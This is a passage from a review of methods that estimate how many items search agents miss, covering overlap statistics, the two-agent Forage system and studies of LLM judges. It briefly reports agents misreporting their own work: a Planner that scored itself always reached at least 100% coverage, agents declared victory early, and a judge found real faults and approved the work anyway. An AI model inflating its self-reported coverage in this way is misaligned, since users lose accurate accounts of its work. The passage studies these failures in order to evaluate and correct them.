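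Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, show what the overlap between agents' findings can establish when the agents tend to find the same items. In their invented example, three AI reviewers together nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of these. Each reviewer finds 30 accepted papers that the other two miss, each pair finds 6 that the third misses, and all three find the remaining 12.

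Reviewers 1 and 2 each found 54 accepted papers, 18 of them in common, so the two-list formula gives an estimate of 54 × 54 ÷ 18 = 162 papers in total. That leaves only 42 that no reviewer found. If the evaluator first sets aside everything reviewer 3 found, reviewers 1 and 2 have 30 papers each, with 6 in common, and the formula gives an estimate of 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 papers that reviewer 3 missed. The second calculation excludes the 12 papers that all three reviewers found, which were probably the easiest to find.

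If the reviewers' finds are unrelated or positively related, at least 150 papers are missing and recall is at most 120 ÷ 270, or 44%. Recall has no useful lower limit, because it would be only 13% if all 800 rejected papers were acceptable. Like Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, Chang and Zhang conclude that determining recall without such assumptions requires judging some of the rejected items. An audit of 192 papers chosen at random from the 800 would estimate the number missed to within about 50, with 95% confidence.

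### A sound test

A sound test of these methods on search agents would start with a population that has a good official register, such as licensed companies on a particular date. The evaluator would define what counts as one item and block the agents from the register and any copies of it. The register must also be independent of the searches. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), the list of 316 eligible records contained only records that at least one of four initial workflows had selected. As the paper acknowledges, such a list can't be used to count the eligible records that all four workflows missed.

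The evaluator would then run perhaps ten separate searches, each without notes from the others. The searches should use different search indexes, query languages and starting sources, such as trade directories, local news and procurement records. Language matters because US-centered coverage can miss items, as it does most of the drugs in the study by Vinogradov and colleagues. But every search should aim to cover the whole population, because dividing it among the agents would make the estimate too high. Where agents specialize, Chang and Zhang suggest making a separate estimate within each specialty.

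Using different indexes helps only if they don't favor the same items. In this invented example, 630 companies exist, each index contains 420 of them, and each search finds half the companies in its index.

| Indexes | Companies in both indexes | Found by each search | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same index twice | 420 | 210 | 105 | 420 |
| Two indexes that favor the same companies | 360 | 210 | 90 | 490 |
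| Two unrelated indexes | 280 | 210 | 70 | 630 |

The evaluator would first merge names that refer to the same company and check whether each one meets the condition. If the estimate included valid companies missing from the register but the gold list did not, this would repeat the mismatch in the supplier study. The simplest way to avoid this is to calculate f₁ and f₂ for registered companies only and compare the estimated total with the number in the register.

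If the estimate is too low, the evaluator could search for each missing company by its exact name. If a company doesn't come up, the agents' tools probably can't reach it; if it does, the agents' queries were too similar or too few. The evaluator should also ask each agent to estimate the total before showing it any overlap figures, to see whether the statistical estimate is more accurate. The test should be repeated on 50 or more populations so that the evaluator can measure the average error and check whether the 95% intervals contain the true total about 95% of the time.

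No published study appears to have run this full test as of December 2026. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) includes most of its parts. Its team ran seven research agents five times each and checked how many of 19 known articles they found. The best agent missed about half. The team did not estimate a total from the overlaps, and each run could list only about 20 articles, which would complicate such an estimate.

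| Study | Searches or samples | Overlap estimate | Known total for the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | one crawl in five linked rounds | yes | no, the list covers only companies |
| Wang and colleagues | repeated draws from closed sources | yes | yes, but described in detail for only one case |
| Li, Xin and colleagues | repeated requests without searching | yes | no, nobody knows how many items a model could name |
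| Pykälä and Kaski | ten runs of one agent | no | no |
| *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus* | 35 runs of seven agents | no | yes, 19 articles |

The 35 runs could still provide a small first test without new searches. An evaluator could count how many of the 19 articles appeared in exactly one run and how many in exactly two, apply Chao's formula, and see how close the result comes to 19.

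## Giving the count to a separate agent

Xie's remedy for denominator blindness is to have one agent search for the items and another estimate how many exist. The argument for it has three steps:

1. An agent that both collects items and judges its own coverage will treat what it found as the total.
2. Better prompts and stronger models don't remove this conflict.
3. A separate agent should therefore estimate the total, using evidence from outside the search.

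Xie gives two reasons for the first step. According to the Forage project page, a single agent has "a systematic incentive to declare victory early". But in *Forage V2*, Xie describes the two agents as partners with the same goal and says the danger is anchoring, in which an agent that knows where its items came from may not look anywhere else. Fixing anchoring might only require giving the agent different information, whereas an incentive problem requires a different judge.

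The conclusion also combines two changes, adding a second agent and using outside evidence. Either change can be made without the other. A single agent could read a website's sitemap before it starts collecting, and a second agent could base its total entirely on the first agent's list. If Forage gives better totals, either change or both could be the cause.

### How Forage works

Forage has two language-model agents, the Evaluator and the Planner, and an ordinary program called the Executor. They work in rounds:

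1. The Evaluator looks for outside evidence of the total, such as a sitemap or database count. It sets a first total, writes a script that calculates coverage, and writes a contract that tells the Planner which fields each record needs.
2. The Planner reads the contract and a summary of the available sources, then writes a script to collect the items. In later rounds it also gets the latest coverage figure and a list of gaps.
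3. The Executor runs the Planner's script and then the Evaluator's.
4. The Evaluator checks the results, revises its total if necessary, and decides whether to start another round.

The Evaluator decides when to stop based on whether its total has settled, whether any sources remain unexplored, and whether more work is likely to find much. A run also ends when progress stalls or the budget runs out. In the graphics-card experiments, the limit was eight rounds, with 15 steps per agent in each round.

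The agents have separate contexts and can't read each other's code. Xie separated them because an Evaluator with access to the Planner's work might count only the items listed in the tables of contents the Planner was using, and a Planner with access to the Evaluator's estimate of 110 items might stop at 110. An early form of this separation failed, and Xie replaced it with a stronger one.

Neither agent can see the other's methods, but both can see the collected items and the coverage figure. A Planner that has 99 items and 90% coverage can therefore work out that the Evaluator expects 110.

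The Evaluator can also revise its total to fit what the Planner has found. In the first Claude Opus 4.6 run, the Planner found more cards than expected, so the Evaluator raised its total from 254 to 280 and then to 285, and the run ended with 100% coverage. Xie wants the Evaluator to investigate before it raises the total, because raising it automatically to match the list would make the coverage figure meaningless. Even a careful revision can add only items that the Planner has found, so it gives no information about items that both agents missed.

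### Results on the two archives

Forage V1 reached 98.8% actual recall on the government announcements and historical publications, compared with the single agent's 15.9%. In a population of 630 items, V1 would miss about eight, while the single agent would miss 530. Xie describes V1's assessment of its own coverage as calibrated but doesn't give the recall gap.

This is a very large improvement, but V1 differed from the single agent in several ways. It had a second agent, a total based on outside sources, repeated rounds with a list of gaps, and probably more computing time. Because an archive's index can provide a count and a list of what to collect, a single agent told to find the index first might have done nearly as well.

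When the Planner in V1 wrote its own scoring script, its evaluation was self-serving, with coverage of at least 100% every time. *Forage V2* doesn't give the actual recall in that test, so it's harder to tell how much the separate Evaluator improved the search itself.

### Results on graphics cards

Forage V2 adds notes that carry over between runs. After each run, both agents write down lessons, such as which websites block automated access or which products count as separate cards, which are then included in the system prompts of later runs. Xie tested this on the catalogue of Nvidia graphics cards, with six runs per condition and both agents in every run.

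| | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 without earlier notes | Sonnet 4.6 with Opus's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final totals | 265–303 | 320–411 | 266–359 |
| Average coverage | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Range of coverage | 98.0–100% | 90.7–96.5% | 92.5–100% |
| Average rounds | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Average cost per run | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |

The notes helped Sonnet work faster. Without them, it spent several rounds fixing errors from Wikipedia tables, such as shifted columns. With them, it usually started with a product list written directly into its script and then searched for specific missing cards.

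The 45% saving excludes the cost of producing the notes. The six Opus runs that produced them cost about $30, and the notes saved $4.27 per Sonnet run, so they would pay for themselves on the eighth run. A user with access to Opus would save nothing by giving its notes to Sonnet, because Opus did the task for slightly less than Sonnet with notes and reported higher coverage.

In a second experiment, Opus collected proteins associated with type 2 diabetes from the UniProt database. Its total was 28 in five runs and 30 in the sixth, and the runs cost $3.08 on average. The totals probably varied less because UniProt has defined records that agents can query directly. But if a relevant protein lacks the right annotation, every run could miss it.

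### What the coverage figures measure

V2 calculates coverage against each run's own total, not a gold list. One Opus run reported 100% coverage of 265 cards, and another reported 98% of 303, or about 297. The run with lower coverage found about 32 more cards by its own count. Those could be cards that the first run missed, or variants that it didn't count separately. Xie acknowledges that coverage can't be compared directly between runs for this reason.

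The comparison between models has the same problem. Sonnet's lowest coverage without notes was 90.7%, and its lowest total was 320. Even if both came from the same run, that run would have counted about 290 cards, more than the final total in five of the six Opus runs. Sonnet may have found cards that Opus missed or counted some cards twice, and the coverage figures can't show which.

If duplicates inflated Sonnet's totals, as Xie thinks, the error was overcounting, the reverse of denominator blindness. Without notes, Sonnet collected between 406 and 3,743 raw records per run. Forage may encourage this error, because from the second round on it prompts every Evaluator to consider whether to expand the total. This is useful when the first estimate was low, but it could increase the overcount when the list contains duplicates.

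Some of the V2 figures are also hard to reconcile. Five of the Sonnet runs with notes collected between 226 and 301 records. If each record describes one card, 226 records can cover at most 85% of the 266 cards, yet reported coverage was at least 92.5% in every run with notes. The record counts and coverage may come from different stages of a run, or some records may count as more than one card. In the protein experiment, reported coverage was 99.9% for the run with a total of 30. Missing one protein would reduce coverage to 96.7%, so the score must include something besides the number of proteins, perhaps missing fields.

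Xie thinks an answer of about 270, with 14% ambiguity, is more useful than a claim of exactly 285, because people can disagree about what counts as a product. A range is more honest than false precision, but the spread between runs measures only how much they disagree, and all of them could have missed the same cards. When the last three Sonnet runs shared notes, the spread fell to zero, although it was no clearer what counts as a card.

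### Three runs that agreed on 266

The last three Sonnet runs with notes all put the total at 266. Xie calls this the strongest evidence that notes improve the estimate of the total as well as the collection. The runs had separate sessions, and their Planners started from different product lists, with 254, 260 and 267 entries.

But the runs were not independent, because they shared accumulated notes. At least one note described how an earlier run had reached 266 and called the figure stable. In the sixth run, the Evaluator justified its total by saying that 266 matched the earlier runs recorded in the notes.

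Xie lists no total of 266 for the Opus runs at any stage, so a Sonnet run probably put the number in the notes, and later runs may have adopted it. If they did, the three matching totals are closer to one estimate than to three independent ones.

Xie writes that "we cannot fully rule out anchoring", but thinks the notes probably gave Sonnet the correct scope, because 266 falls within the range that Opus found independently. This is weak support, since Sonnet was working from Opus's notes. The Opus runs weren't fully independent either, because each one after the first could read the notes from earlier runs. Their first three totals were 285, 303 and 274, and their last three were 269, 273 and 265. The later totals are closer together, which could mean Opus had settled on a better definition or the notes had made it less likely to look for more cards.

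A researcher could separate these explanations by removing every total from the notes, keeping the advice about sources and definitions, and repeating the runs. They could also put a false total, such as 230, in the notes and see whether the Evaluator corrected it.

### Whether the outside evidence was independent

A separate count is most useful when it comes from a source the collecting agent didn't use. The most complete source for the graphics cards was probably the website TechPowerUp, whose database has about 3,300 entries. It blocked automated access, so the Evaluator relied on Wikipedia's articles about each series of cards instead.

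The Planners often used Wikipedia too. Other Planners wrote a list of cards into their scripts, presumably from the model's memory or earlier notes. Since both agents ran the same model and often read the same website, they probably missed many of the same cards. Hiding each agent's code from the other doesn't remove that overlap.

In one of the notes, the agent estimates that Wikipedia covers about 95% of the consumer desktop cards on TechPowerUp, but doesn't explain how it estimated this without access to the database. If the estimate is right and both agents used only Wikipedia, a run could show 100% coverage while missing about one card in 20. A sitemap or database count would be much better evidence, as long as it counted the items the user wanted.

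### Separate judges can miss the same things

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, separate checkers accepted false totals when they saw the same incomplete tool output as the agent. Separate judges can also overlook omissions even when they have all the information they need. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges transcripts of medical consultations and notes summarizing them. They removed, added or changed one fact in copies of the notes, then tested whether each judge scored the faulty copy lower than the correct one. Across eight versions of the judge, this happened 79–94% of the time for added or changed facts but only 50–63% of the time for omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

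The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The best of the eight original judges flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of correct notes, barely better than chance. A pipeline that did the listing and checking in separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, and a single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

These results support having Forage's Evaluator look for outside evidence before it checks the list. They also show that giving the job to a separate model isn't enough. But even the best method missed most of the omissions, and the judges in this experiment had a complete transcript from which to list the facts. An agent searching the web may have no source that covers the whole population.

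*Judging Is Not Enumerating* found a similar weakness when models reviewed lists of answers. The models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

### Prompts, models and the Evaluator's own judgment

Xie's second step, that better prompts and models won't help, is also too strong. Opus and Sonnet gave very different totals with the same two-agent design, and adding notes to Sonnet's system prompt brought its totals closer to Opus's.

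Anthropic's account of building software with separate generating and judging agents partly supports Xie. It reports that making a separate judge more skeptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own output. But at first, the judge would find real faults, decide they were unimportant, and approve the work anyway. It graded reasonably only after several rounds of changes to its prompt.

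When Anthropic moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it no longer needed a separate judge for tasks the new model could do reliably alone, though the judge still helped with harder ones. This suggests that the value of independent evaluation depends on the task, whereas Xie holds that it remains valuable however capable the model is. But Anthropic was judging designs and software, so its results don't show whether a stronger model would make better estimates of an unknown total.

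Reasoning before answering can also correct some short lists without a second agent. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models saw 15 words and had to list those that met a simple rule. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's F1 score from 0.673 to 0.976, almost the same as when it judged the words one at a time. But the model already had all the candidates, so it didn't have to find any or estimate how many existed.

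Forage also leaves one agent judging its own work, because the Evaluator sets the total and then decides whether it is good enough. Xie recognizes that the Evaluator may accept its own standard too soon. To try to prevent this, Forage makes the Evaluator answer questions each round, gives it a memory of its earlier estimates, and runs further rounds in which the Planner might find something new. Xie adds that the pair's judgment depends partly on the model's ability to follow these instructions. If prompts and capable models can make an Evaluator question its own total, they may also help an agent that works alone.

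Xie acknowledges another drawback of keeping the agents apart. If the Planner runs out of steps without returning anything, the Evaluator's only information is that the round produced no new results, so it can't distinguish a Planner that was stuck from one that was making progress. In an enumeration task, such a round could look like evidence that no items remain.

Xie lists other limits. One person ran all the experiments on a limited budget and tested only tasks whose answers don't change over time. Xie also doesn't claim that notes from one task help with a different one.

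### The missing comparison

To find out what makes the count more accurate, researchers would need to test one agent and two agents, each with and without an outside count, and score every run against a gold list. No published study appears to have done this as of December 2026. The table shows what three explanations predict about claimed coverage.

| Condition | Self-judging causes the error | Missing information causes it | Both changes are necessary |
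|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no outside count | too high | too high | too high |
| One agent, outside count | too high | accurate | too high |
| Two agents, no outside count | accurate | too high | too high |
| Two agents, outside count | accurate | accurate | accurate |

The last column is closest to Xie's position. V1 seems to have compared only the first and last rows, for which all three explanations make the same predictions. Testing the middle rows would show which explanation is right. If one agent with an outside count did as well as two, for example, users wouldn't need the second agent.

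All four conditions should use the same model, search tools and total number of steps, and the agents should have no notes from earlier runs. Where the design excludes an outside count, the researchers would have to block sitemaps and index pages that reveal one. They would also hide the gold list from the agents. For each run, they would record actual recall, claimed coverage and the agent's estimate of the total. These measurements would show whether a condition improved the search, the estimate or both.

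The researchers should also include some outdated or inflated counts. An agent that copies whatever number it receives would do well when the count is correct, but a user also needs to know whether the agent would notice a wrong count.
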